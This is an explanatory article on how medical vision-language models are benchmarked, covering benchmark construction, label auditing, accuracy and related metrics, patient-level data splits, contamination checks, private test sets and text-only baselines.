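# Evaluating medical multimodal models: building benchmarks, choosing between accuracy and macro-F1, and comparing open models with proprietary ones

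## Medical multimodal models and how they are tested

Medical multimodal models are AI systems that read medical images, such as X-rays, skin photographs, tissue slides and CT scans, together with text, and answer questions about them. The usual kind is the vision-language model, which answers in text. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. Early benchmarks were small. VQA-RAD, which was released in 2018 and is still used, has 3,515 questions about 315 radiology images. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has about 696,000 questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies.

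*QoQ-Med* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a typical question. The model receives a frontal chest X-ray and must name the main finding from a list of five allowed answers: no finding, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), lung consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). The correct reply is "Pleural Effusion". Without the list, a model might write "some fluid at the left base", and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as correct.

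The model's image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The output is normally a sentence or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. An older image classifier gives a probability for each disease, so its user can choose how high the probability must be to count as a yes, which isn't possible with a written "yes".

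Most encoders accept only flat images, so developers cut three-dimensional scans into slices, but the number they use varies. Dai and colleagues pass 4 frames to the model. *ClinFusion* (Yuan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 slices by default, and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 85, which come to 21,760 tokens. Models in different papers can therefore receive quite different inputs from the same CT scan.

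### Kinds of model

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers it acquires in training). A proprietary model is available only through its maker's service, and the maker can change or withdraw it. Yuan and colleagues used the proprietary models GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a paper of July 2026. A month later, *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) reported on GPT-5.6. The open general-purpose models in *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, include Qwen3.5 VL, Gemma 4, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-4.6V.

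When a medical model is called "open", often only its weights are public. According to *OpenMedQ* (2026), most published medical vision-language models are released without their weights, their training data or both. Without the training data, outsiders cannot check whether it included the test questions. Licences can also restrict how open weights are used. The Decoder notes that Google's terms for its open-weight MedGemma models require approval as a medical device before anyone uses the weights for direct diagnosis or treatment.

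Most developers of medical models take a general model, called the base model, and train it further on medical data to produce a medically adapted model. Google made MedGemma 1.5 from Gemma 3, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025) made Lingshu from Qwen2.5-VL, and ClinFusion builds on Qwen3-VL. Comparing an adapted model with its base should show how much the medical training helped, and sometimes the gain looks large. On OmniMedVQA, a benchmark covering many types of medical image, Xu and colleagues report 63.6% for the 7B (seven-billion-parameter) base model and 82.9% for Lingshu.

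Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?*, tested the same two models, at least by name, on the same benchmark and got 60.7% and 64.4%, a gain of about 4 points where Xu and colleagues found 19. The discrepancy may come from the evaluation code, since Xu and colleagues used their own kit while Liu and colleagues ran each model's official code, or from differences in the version of Lingshu or the selection of questions. It is still a good reason not to judge the value of medical training from a single table. Liu and colleagues also found that large general models matched or beat medical ones on several benchmarks. Medical adaptation can also reduce general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Gemma 3 4B scores 43.6% and MedGemma 1.5 4B only 33.8%.

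The last distinction is whether a model has been trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Models with this training are called reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are proprietary examples. DeepSeek-R1 is open-weight but reads only text, and Med-R1, MedVLM-R1 and QoQ-Med are open-weight medical reasoning models. The distinction is not sharp in practice, because a prompt can ask any model to work step by step, as Liu and colleagues did with all of theirs. Sellergren and colleagues switched on MedGemma's "thinking" for some text benchmarks by adding one line to its instructions. Reasoning training also doesn't reliably improve performance on images. When Xu and colleagues gave Lingshu 7B a further round of it, the model's average over seven image benchmarks went from 61.8% to 61.5%. They hypothesize that the difficulty lies in perceiving the image rather than in reasoning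 about it.

### Forms of test

The chest X-ray question above is single-label classification, because exactly one category is right. Grading diabetic eye disease from a retinal photograph, on a five-step scale from none to proliferative, is also single-label classification.

A chest X-ray can show more than one finding. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of false findings in model answers, 491 of the 856 chest X-rays have two or more. Multi-label classification allows for this by letting the correct answer be a set, such as cardiomegaly and pleural effusion together. If a model names only one of the two, it gets no credit under an exact-match rule but partial credit if the scorer treats each label as a separate yes-or-no decision. Sellergren and colleagues instead ask about one condition at a time and instruct the model to end with "Final Answer: yes" or "Final Answer: no".

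Multiple choice is the easiest format to score, and ReXVQA uses it throughout, with four options per question. Guessing yields 25%, so the 26.6% that Pal and colleagues measured for LLaVA, an early open general-purpose model, is close to chance. They could extract no valid option from 2.4% of its replies, so any score also partly measures whether the model follows the format. The difficulty depends largely on the wrong options. One of Google's skin-disease tests covers 136 conditions, but each question offers only the true diagnosis and three others drawn at random. MedGemma 1.5 scored 73.5% on this test, which is much easier than picking the diagnosis out of all 136 conditions.

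Free-text tests ask for an answer in the model's own words, from a short phrase to a full radiology report. In *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) score closed, yes-or-no questions by accuracy. For open questions, where comparing words would penalize a correct synonym, they had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 100. Other teams still count the words a reply shares with the reference answer. By that measure, MedGemma fell from 72.3 to 59.8 on SLAKE, a radiology benchmark, between versions 1 and 1.5. Sellergren and colleagues acknowledge a minor regression but note that SLAKE's reference answers follow no standard wording, so it is hard to say how much of the drop reflects worse medical answers rather than different phrasing.

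For reports, Yuan and colleagues use a language model to sort individual claims into matched, missed and invented findings. A paper on a multimodal model may also include tests without images. For example, *MedGPT-oss* (2026), on an open model with 20 billion parameters, covers visual questions, report writing and text-only medical questions. A count of the benchmarks a model wins can combine all these types of test.

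Finally, a test can measure how well a model locates something in an image. Google's prompt for this is "Where is the {object}?", and the model replies with the corners of a box. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the model's box and the reference box share, divided by the total area they cover. IoU is strict, since two boxes of 100 square centimetres each that overlap by 50 cover 150 in all and score only 0.33. On chest anatomy, MedGemma 1.5 averages 0.38, compared with 0.06 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.39 for the proprietary Gemini 3 Pro.

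*CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 models on a sequence of chest X-ray tasks. The models first detect a lesion, then judge and correct its outline and describe its features. They did adequately at detection, but their accuracy dropped steeply on the later tasks. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that a model has located the lesion.

### Counting right and wrong answers

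A yes-or-no answer about a single finding has four possible outcomes. In *HalluCXR*, 275 of the 856 X-rays show pleural effusion. This example assumes that the other 581 do not, and that a hypothetical model answers "yes" 300 times, 220 of them correctly.

| | Effusion present | Effusion absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers yes | 220 true positives | 80 false positives | 300 |
| Model answers no | 55 false negatives | 501 true negatives | 556 |
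| Total | 275 | 581 | 856 |

Four quantities come straight from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of cases that have the finding: 275 / 856, or 32%.
- Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of those cases that the model catches: 220 / 275, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that the model correctly clears: 501 / 581, or 86%.
- Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right: 220 / 300, or 73%.

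Recall and specificity each use one column of the table, so they need not change when the mix of patients does. Precision uses a row and changes a great deal. If the same model is used in a clinic where 5% of patients have an effusion, then among 1,000 X-rays, 50 show one and the model catches 40. It wrongly flags about 131 of the other 950. Precision is now 40 / 171, or 23%, so most of the alarms are false. F1 combines precision and recall, so it also depends on the mix of patients.

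The people who build a benchmark often decide how common each condition is in it. *HalluCXR* selects its images by number of findings, so its 32% rate of effusion is not the rate in any hospital. Sellergren and colleagues balanced their internal CT and MRI tests between positive and negative cases for each condition, which makes for a clean test, but that balance would be unusual in a clinic.

If there are several labels, each label gets its own table. The same procedure works for several exclusive classes, with one class at a time counted as "present" and the rest as "absent".

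### Data splits and zero-shot use

Benchmark builders usually divide their data into training, validation and test splits. A model learns from the training split. Its developers use the validation split to make choices, such as which prompt to use or when to stop training, and should use the test split only to measure the result. ReXVQA has 572,952 questions for training, 40,878 for validation and 40,826 for public testing. Pal and colleagues also keep a private test set of 41,007 questions. Developers submit predictions, and the benchmark's maintainers score them.

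Training and test sets must be split by patient. The 856 images in *HalluCXR* come from 220 people, nearly four images each, and randomly splitting the images in such a collection would put images of the same patient in both sets. The splits in older benchmarks are not always sound. Sellergren and colleagues replaced the original split of VQA-RAD to keep its test questions from leaking into training.

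A model has an advantage when its test data come from the same source as its training data, even if no example appears in both. Google trained MedGemma 1.5 on about 336,000 tissue slides with their pathology reports, then tested it on 9,614 others from the same internal collection. It scored 49.4 on a measure of overlap with the pathologists' wording, against 12.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that lead presumably comes from knowledge of pathology and some from familiarity with how those particular reports are phrased. On MedXpertQA, a set of very hard exam questions from outside MedGemma's training sources, MedGemma 1.5 scored 26.4% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4%.

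Zero-shot use means giving a model a task without any training examples of that task. The term is common for encoders that place images and text in one numerical space. According to Google Research's *MedGemma* page, such an encoder classifies an image by comparing its numbers with those of each class name. For a vision-language model, zero-shot means asking the question without first giving examples. The opposite is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the task itself.

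Fine-tuning on a benchmark can affect scores far more than the choice of model. On yes-or-no questions from PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, Zhong and colleagues measured 54.7% for the general model LLaVA and 57.4% for its medical counterpart, LLaVA-Med, both off the shelf. After light fine-tuning on PathVQA's training data, the two reached 91.4% and 92.3%. Fine-tuning added about 35 points, while the general and medical models differed by only one to three. A table that compares a fine-tuned open model with an off-the-shelf proprietary one therefore reflects the difference in fine-tuning as much as the difference between the models.

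### The practical question

Yuan and colleagues report that ClinFusion, which anyone can download, outperforms proprietary models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash on 13 of 16 multimodal benchmarks. Such reports are now common. Xu and colleagues report that Lingshu outperforms GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and in ReXVQA the small MedGemma 4B scores 83% against 63% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was already an older model. Proprietary models do better on some other tests. On Polish specialist examinations, Pokrywka and colleagues found that only GPT-5.6 scored above their approximate human reference, and ClinFusion trails Gemini-3-Flash on MedXpertQA.

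A radiology department that reads about the 13 wins could run the open model on its own machines, so that no patient image leaves the building, or pay for a proprietary service. Yuan and colleagues' result bears on that choice only to the extent that the benchmark questions resemble the department's own cases and need the image to answer, the metrics measure what matters, the open and proprietary models were tested under fair conditions, the margins exceed chance, and the proprietary model in the table is still the one on sale.

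## Building a clinical benchmark from patient images and labels

Benchmark builders decide how closely their questions resemble a radiology department's own cases. They rarely recruit patients. Most take images and diagnoses that hospitals or publishers have already released, turn them into questions, and try to keep those questions out of models' training data. Mistakes at any of these stages may not be visible in the final scores.

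### Deciding what to measure

Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) wanted VQA-RAD, the benchmark they present in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, to contain questions that a clinician would ask a colleague. They took images from MedPix, an open archive of radiology teaching cases, using one per patient, and fifteen clinical trainees wrote questions that could be answered from the image alone. SLAKE's makers worked in a similar way with 642 images from three open collections. According to the survey *Medical Visual Question Answering* (2021), experienced doctors chose from preset questions or reworded them. *Vision–Language Model for Visual Question Answering in Medical Imagery* counts 32,799 questions on 4,998 images in PathVQA. PathVQA's images come from textbooks and an online pathology library, and software generated the questions from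 the captions. Lau and colleagues had criticized an earlier caption-based benchmark because people could not understand some of its questions.

Converting classification datasets in bulk takes far less work per question, because every image already has a label and a template can turn each pair into a question. OmniMedVQA converted 73 datasets and GMAI-MMBench converted 284. *CLIMB* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 44 datasets containing 4.51 million samples, and *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) used 410 datasets. These benchmarks mostly measure recognition, meaning whether a model can name what a picture shows.

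*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MedThinkVQA, a benchmark meant to test diagnosis as radiologists practise it. Its cases come from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed database of teaching cases run by the European Society of Radiology. The model receives a clinical history and an average of 6.62 images, then picks one of five diagnoses. The multimodal part of MedXpertQA also includes clinical scenarios, but averages 1.43 images per question. A wrong answer on this kind of question can come from misreading an image or from not knowing the disease. When two medical experts went through 50 MedThinkVQA answers step by step, 77% of the faulty steps involved a misread image.

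| Benchmark | Size | Images | Source of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 3,515 questions | 315 | MedPix teaching cases |
| SLAKE | 14,028 questions in English and Chinese | 642 | Three open image collections |
| PathVQA | 32,799 questions | 4,998 | Textbooks and an online library |
| OmniMedVQA | 127,995 questions | 118,010 | 73 classification datasets |
| GMAI-MMBench | About 26,000 questions | About one per question | 284 public and hospital datasets |
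| CLIMB | 4.51 million samples | Images, scans, heart traces, genes and more | 44 public datasets |
| MMBU | About 78,000 questions | One per question | 410 public datasets |
| MedXpertQA, multimodal part | 2,000 questions | 1.43 per question | Medical examinations |
| MedThinkVQA | 8,067 cases, 720 of them for testing | 6.62 per case | Eurorad teaching cases |

These sizes are hard to compare. One of CLIMB's datasets has head CT scans of 82 patients, with about 30 slices each, and Dai and colleagues count 2,501 records in it, so each slice must be a record. One dataset of chest CTs accounts for 1.79 million of CLIMB's 4.51 million samples, and these are presumably slices too. A large total also doesn't guarantee a large test set. CLIMB has 212,243 training records from the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, but only 225 test records.

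A large benchmark does not necessarily resemble clinical work. MedPix and Eurorad both contain teaching cases, and few doctors submit a normal X-ray as one.

### Selecting the datasets

Dai and colleagues excluded datasets that require ethics board approval or have restrictive licences. They took the most widely cited of the remaining datasets, then added others that covered new tasks, neglected kinds of data such as ultrasound, and countries with little representation, including Vietnam, Iraq, India and Brazil. Starting with the most cited datasets makes results easy to compare with earlier papers, but developers are also most likely to have trained on them.

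D'Cunha and colleagues tried to avoid that problem. Two clinicians, two laboratory scientists and two bioinformaticians first listed the specialties, image types and body parts that MMBU should cover, and revised the list four times. The team included only public datasets with a clear licence, sharp images and labels made by people rather than language models. They also excluded datasets that developers often use to train medical vision-language models, such as collections of figures from the medical literature.

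The selection took three rounds:

1. Experts proposed datasets for each item on the list and found 122 that met the criteria.
2. An AI search agent looked through Zenodo, Kaggle, Papers with Code and Hugging Face, which are public repositories, for categories with too few datasets. After four annotators had checked its finds against the original descriptions, about 1,200 more candidates remained.
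3. Five experts went through the whole pool and removed datasets with missing annotations, corrupted files, unclear licences or formatting errors. That left 440, from which the team chose 410.

Of the 410 datasets, 250 are for classification, 84 have outlines drawn around structures, and 76 have boxes around objects. They cover 35 types of image, including CT and electron microscopy.

The exclusion rule removes the most obvious sources of contamination, but it does not guarantee that the images are absent from a model's training data. For most models that data is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which of the 410 datasets a given model was trained on. MMBU also shares some images with GMAI-MMBench, which has been public since 2024.

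### Checking where the labels come from

The labels a benchmark treats as correct can range from a pathologist's finding under the microscope to a finding that software inferred from a sentence in a report. CLIMB contains examples of most kinds. In the skin-cancer dataset ISIC-2020, a biopsy confirmed every malignant lesion, while the benign labels rest on biopsy, follow-up or agreement between experts. Seventeen radiologists with at least eight years' experience labelled the Vietnamese chest X-rays in VinDr-CXR. For MIMIC-CXR, a far larger set of chest X-rays, software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports.

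Biopsy is the strongest of these sources of labels, but it exists only for lesions that a doctor thought suspicious enough to sample, and it doesn't prevent errors made later. The labels in CMMD, a Chinese mammography dataset, are based on biopsies, yet Dai and colleagues found problems in the labels as distributed and excluded the dataset from their experiments until experts could check it.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, audited some of the text-mined labels in MIMIC-CXR. They had Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model, read reports and answer a question about each finding, then flagged the 1,378 labels that disagreed with its answers. Three radiologists reviewed these, and a fourth, a chest specialist, settled the cases where all three differed. The original label was correct in 19% of the flagged cases, Med-PaLM 2's in 66%, and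 neither in 15%.

So at least 1,100 of the original labels were wrong. The audit covered only disputed labels, so the 19% doesn't estimate accuracy for MIMIC-CXR as a whole. The radiologists also checked labels against the reports, so if the original radiologist had overlooked a fracture, the "corrected" label would still be "no fracture".

In the same audit, all three expert reviewers agreed on 77% of the labels, two outvoted the third on 21%, and all three differed on 2%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The audit selected difficult cases, but the reviewers only had to read text. In VQA-RAD, where people answered questions about images with the help of captions, agreement between pairs of annotators averaged 0.85 on an F1 scale, and 280 question-answer pairs needed closer review.

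Disagreement this large makes a high score harder to interpret. If two competent readers give different answers to a tenth of the questions and the benchmark keeps one reader's answers, a model can gain several points by matching that reader's habits. A benchmark should therefore report how many people labelled each case, how often they agreed and how disagreements were resolved.

Models can help find bad labels. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) includes 288 test images that are supposed to have no lesion. On 26 of them, at least seven of nine models reported a finding. Some of those images may well contain a lesion, and a radiologist could re-examine all 26 in an afternoon. The models might also share a bias, so benchmark builders can use their agreement to choose images for review but shouldn't change a label on that basis alone.

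### Turning a label into a question

CLIMB builds each question and answer from an image, its label and the list of labels its dataset allows. For a retinal photograph labeled "Moderate DR" (moderate diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease), CLIMB uses a template to tell the model that the picture is a retinal image, ask it to grade the retinopathy and list the five grades. The correct answer is "Moderate DR". If several labels can apply at once, CLIMB uses the exact-match rule.

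This process discards clinical context. Suppose a patient in the head CT dataset is a 71-year-old who takes blood thinners and fell the day before the scan. (The patient is invented, but the slices and labels follow the dataset's format.) A converter takes one slice labelled "Has Hemorrhage" and produces a question that omits the patient's age, medication and fall: "Above is a slice from a head CT. Does it show a haemorrhage? Choose from: No Hemorrhage, Has Hemorrhage."

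| What the radiologist has | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| The fall, the blood thinners and the patient's age | Nothing |
| About 30 slices, each at two brightness settings, for brain and for bone | One slice at one setting |
| Room to write "possible small haemorrhage, repeat the scan tomorrow" | A choice between yes and no |
| The next day's scan | Nothing |

The missing slices matter because a small bright spot can be blood, calcium or the edge of a bone, and radiologists often tell these apart by scrolling through adjacent slices. Labels can also be wrong if a dataset has one label for a whole scan and the converter copies it to every slice. Many slices with the answer "Has Hemorrhage" will then show no blood, and a model that reads them correctly will lose points.

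A patient's history changes how likely a haemorrhage is before anyone looks at the scan, so it also affects how a reader should interpret a doubtful spot. MedThinkVQA keeps the history, which is one of its main advantages over converted datasets.

Benchmarks often discard uncertainty that the source dataset records. CheXpert's labels distinguish "positive" from "uncertain" findings, but CLIMB's evaluation uses only the positive ones, so a possible pneumonia apparently counts the same as no pneumonia. Merging datasets loses further detail. Dai and colleagues combined "Lung Opacity" from CheXpert with "Infiltration" from VinDr-CXR to get a single vocabulary, although the two terms do not mean quite the same thing.

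The question's wording can also give away part of the answer. Asking whether "the tumour" is benign or malignant, for example, reveals that there is a tumour. D'Cunha and colleagues told their annotators to leave out disease names, clinical outcomes, acronyms and anything that suggested malignancy, and to ask only about what is visible in the image. An MMBU-style question might ask which category fits a light-microscopy image of a stained human lung biopsy. The diagnoses then appear only in the answer options, or not at all if the question is open-ended.

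MMBU has three versions of each question. One has no context, another names the type of image, and the fullest also gives details such as the specimen, the stain, the preparation and the part of the body. The benchmark has four tasks: classifying a whole image, classifying a region marked by an outline, classifying a region marked by a box, and finding an object. Each task comes with and without answer options, which makes 24 combinations with the three versions. Two results reported as "MMBU accuracy" may therefore come from rather different questions.

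Three experts rechecked the final datasets, templates and descriptions. The eight annotators were a pathologist, a surgeon and six biomedical engineers or informaticians, most of them with one to three years' experience. None was a radiologist, which is a weakness in a benchmark with so many CT, MRI and X-ray images. However, the labels came from the original datasets.

### Writing the wrong options

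The easiest source of wrong options is the dataset's own label list, as in CLIMB. This works for the five grades of retinopathy, where neighbouring grades are easy to confuse. It fails if a dataset has only one label, because the question then has only one possible answer. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) excludes such questions from its evaluation, which uses VQA-RAD, SLAKE and an open-access part of OmniMedVQA.

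Yao and colleagues had better material. Each Eurorad case comes with a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that an expert considered before settling on one. They started their test set from 2,996 cases whose lists had at least five entries, so every wrong option was a diagnosis that a specialist had thought worth considering. They then removed cases in several steps:

- In 137 cases the clinical history gave away the diagnosis, by name, by synonym or in a phrase such as "rule out X".
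- In 1,254 cases, groups of text-only language models could all find the answer without the images.
- They cut another 706 cases to reduce a bias in the length of the options and to balance diseases and image types.

The correct answer was the longest of the five options in more than half of the cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance, because experts describe the true diagnosis in more detail than the alternatives. Models scored 5 to 10 points higher on those cases. Anyone building a multiple-choice test can check for this length bias in a few minutes by measuring how often the longest option is correct.

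When a case had more than five candidates, Yao and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini on it and preferred to keep the wrong answers it chose. This makes the test harder, especially for o4-mini and probably for models that make similar mistakes. It would be unfair to compare o4-mini's score with that of a model that wasn't used to choose the options.

Options can also be too hard to tell apart. *Med-CMR*, a benchmark of complex visual reasoning, often uses wrong options that differ from the right one by a small detail, such as which layer of the stomach wall contains a lesion, so answering requires close inspection of the image. But in one published example, about a defect in a bladder wall, options B and D are identical. Neither is correct, so the question still has a valid answer, but only four distinct options instead of five. A script that checks for duplicate options would have found the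 error.

### Splitting by patient

VQA-RAD has one image per patient, so splitting it by image would have kept the training and test patients separate. Instead, the test set consists of 300 of the 1,515 free-form questions, drawn at random, plus 151 paraphrases. Each image has about five free-form questions. An image with five would stay out of the training set only if all five were drawn for the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,000. Yang and colleagues found that 202 of the 203 test images also appear in the training set.

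Reworded test questions can also leak into VQA-RAD's training set. Yang and colleagues count 1,797 training questions, while *Vision–Language Model for Visual Question Answering in Medical Imagery* uses 3,064. The other 1,267 are questions that the trainees made by fitting existing questions into templates while keeping the answers. A team that trains on all 3,064 is almost certainly training on reworded test questions. Yang and colleagues made a new split with 735 test questions and no images shared between training and test, and other teams have adopted image-separated splits. If a model has trained on VQA-RAD, its score on the dataset is close to meaningless unless the split is named.

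SLAKE's split is better. According to *Free Form Medical Visual Question Answering in Radiology* (2024), its makers divided it by image, with 450 images for training and 96 each for validation and testing. But many of the images are slices from CT and MRI scans, so one patient's slices may appear in more than one set. *MedAD-R1* (2026) has the same weakness on a larger scale. Its dataset keeps all questions about an image together but divides the 38,422 images without regard to patients.

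The safest procedure is to assign patients to splits before doing anything else. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019), a review of leakage in brain imaging, describes how versions of the same image end up in more than one split when researchers rotate or crop images to get more training data before splitting. Questions that compare two images carry the same risk, so *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) forms its image pairs only after splitting and takes both images from the same split.

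Public datasets often lack patient identifiers. For those datasets, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* groups near-identical images and keeps each group in the same split. Two dissimilar images of one patient can still end up in different splits, so the study also repeats its analysis without the test cases that most resemble a training image. Patients can also overlap when a training set and a benchmark draw on the same source. *RadSight* (2026) trains on AbdomenAtlas, a collection of abdominal CT scans that also supplies one of its benchmarks. It uses the benchmark's own patient split, which keeps the test patients out of its training data.

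### Searching for contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. Vangala, Guda and colleagues looked for it in three popular collections of brain MRI images (*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, 2026). Their method and results are useful to anyone who has to check a benchmark for contamination.

Perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short code and compares the codes, is the usual tool for finding duplicates. With a common setting, it flagged 93% of the test images in a chest X-ray dataset that had no duplicates. Medical images of one body part simply look too much alike. Vangala and colleagues instead shrank every image to 64 × 64 grey pixels and calculated the correlation between each test image *a* and each training image *b*:

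ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness values of pixel *i*, and ā and b̄ are the two images' averages. Changes in overall brightness or contrast don't affect ρ, and resaving the file barely does. Pairs with ρ of 0.98 or above counted as duplicates. This threshold flagged none of the chest X-rays, but it flagged 460 of 1,600 test images (29%) in Nickparvar, the most popular brain collection. Raising it to 0.995 still flagged 432, so the result hardly depends on the exact cut-off.

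SARTAJ, another of the collections, was worse. Of its 394 test images, 259 had a near copy in the training set and 88 were byte-for-byte identical to a training image. CLIMB's "Brain Tumor" dataset is SARTAJ, with the same 2,870 training and 394 test images. According to the Nickparvar collection's documentation, SARTAJ's images of glioma, a type of brain tumour, are also in the wrong categories. A benchmark that combines dozens of datasets inherits the faults of each one, and these are hard to see from the combined score.

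The Nickparvar dataset had problems besides duplicates. Vangala and colleagues recovered patient identifiers for 201 of the test images, and 192 of these (96%) had another slice from the same patient in the training set. They also trained a simple classifier only on file properties such as dimensions, file size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy (recall averaged over the classes) in separating tumour from no-tumour images was 0.959, compared with 0.989 for the best neural network. It could do this because the healthy images came from a different source than most of the tumour images. The networks weren't given the file properties, but the pixels also carry traces of the source.

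Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of network on Nickparvar and tested them with and without the 460 duplicate images. Balanced accuracy was on average 0.009 higher without the duplicates, although one would expect removing them to lower it. Perhaps the duplicates were no easier than the other images, or 12 rounds of training were too few for the networks to memorize them. The traces of the source may also have made memorizing unnecessary. A stable score after removing duplicates is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark is sound. The result also does not show that duplicates are harmless elsewhere, since large models may train for longer and on several copies of the same collection.

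Source traces help explain why a model does better on a test when it was trained on data from the same source. It can learn that a certain sharpness or framing goes with "no tumour". A model that wasn't trained on that collection can't use this cue, even if it interprets MRI equally well.

All these checks require access to the training data. For proprietary models, and for most open-weight ones, outsiders can only look for signs of memorization. Yao and colleagues used a method called MELD, which gives a model the beginning of a test item and measures how closely its continuation matches the real text. They found no evidence of severe contamination, which is mildly reassuring. But a model can learn from a published case without being able to reproduce its text, and the method doesn't test whether the model was trained on the images.

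### Keeping a private test set

If nobody can inspect a model's training data, benchmark builders can at least keep some test questions private. D'Cunha and colleagues built MMBU's hard set from 12,465 questions that have no answer options. They published 3,162 with answers so that anyone can test a model, and kept the other 9,303 private for verified evaluation.

All nine models with published results scored lower on the private questions than on the public ones, but this gap cannot be used to measure contamination. The private part also includes datasets whose licences prevent republication, so the two parts differ in content, and D'Cunha and colleagues warn against reading the gap as a measure of difficulty. To measure contamination, the benchmark's maintainers would have to divide one pool of questions at random and publish half.

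MMBU's private set also offers limited protection, because only the questions are private. The images come from datasets that anyone can obtain, often with their labels, so a developer may already have trained a model on them even if the exact questions are new. Testing a proprietary model also exposes the questions, because the benchmark's maintainers have to send them and the images through the developer's service. The maintainers should check beforehand whether the developer may keep this data or train on it.

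New cases avoid most of these problems. Yang and colleagues suggest prospective studies, which enroll patients after the study has begun, as one way to reduce the risk, though they note that such studies usually cost more and take longer. A hospital can run a cheaper version by selecting a few hundred of its own scans taken after the model's release, having two radiologists label them independently, and never putting them online.

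## Checking that the questions cannot be answered without the image

Keeping a test private stops a model from memorizing the answers, but the model may still work them out from the text of the questions. Its score then partly measures medical knowledge or skill at taking tests, rather than how well it reads images. According to *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), researchers had measured this effect in general visual question answering by 2016. Many medical evaluations still don't test for it. For example, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study with 298 radiology questions, did not run the models without the images and, by its own account, could not isolate what the images contributed.

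### Clues in the text

A question about an image often comes with a vignette, a short description of the patient that may be enough for a diagnosis. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "pneumonia" because a productive cough and fever often accompany pneumonia in its training data. The answer is reasonable, since a doctor would use the same association, but it doesn't show that the model can read a chest X-ray.

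Uneven answer positions also let a model beat chance without the image. If B is correct in 40% of a set of four-option questions, a model that always picks B scores 40% instead of 25%. Shuffling the options fixes this. Questions from the same template may also nearly all have the same answer. If the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" nine times out of ten, a model can score 90% on that template by always answering "no".

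Wrong options can also be so implausible that nobody needs the image to reject them. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) presents 65,464 tests in which a model must choose between two captions for an image. Each wrong caption replaces one medical term in the correct caption with a random term from the same category. In one pair, the correct caption describes a plain chest X-ray that shows fluid around both lungs, and the wrong one describes an arteriography (an X-ray study of the arteries) with the same finding. Anyone who knows how doctors usually look for such fluid can choose correctly without seeing the image.

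Limanond and colleagues argue that models cannot solve their test from the text alone, because the four medical models they tried scored only 50% to 62%, and three of them process each caption separately. But the models are several years old, and the only one that reads both captions together, LLaVA-Med, gave a usable answer to 48.4% of the questions. They did not run a text-only test, and a strong current language model might do well on one.

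### Calculating the floor

A benchmark's floor is the score a model can reach without the images. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Run the models on every question with the images removed.
2. Find the most common answer to each template, and calculate the score for giving that answer every time.
3. Take the higher of the two scores as the floor.
4. Subtract the floor from each model's score with images, and report this margin beside the score.

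For example, an invented chest X-ray benchmark has 1,000 questions from three templates:

| Template | Questions | Most common answer | Correct if always given | Correct by random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pleural effusion? (yes or no) | 400 | No | 280 | 200 |
| Which lung is affected? (left, right or both) | 300 | Right | 150 | 100 |
| What is the main finding? (five options) | 300 | No finding | 120 | 60 |
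| Total | 1,000 | | 550 | 360 |

A model scores 68% with images and 51% without. Always giving the same answer scores 55%, so the model beats that baseline by only 13 points. Comparing it with random guessing would overstate the gain at 32 points.

The wording of the prompt affects the text-only score. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1 without images under two prompts. The first was the original prompt, which still referred to an image. The second added that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in a benchmark only when it behaves as if it had an image, though the experiment doesn't establish why accuracy fell. An evaluator can run both versions and keep the higher score.

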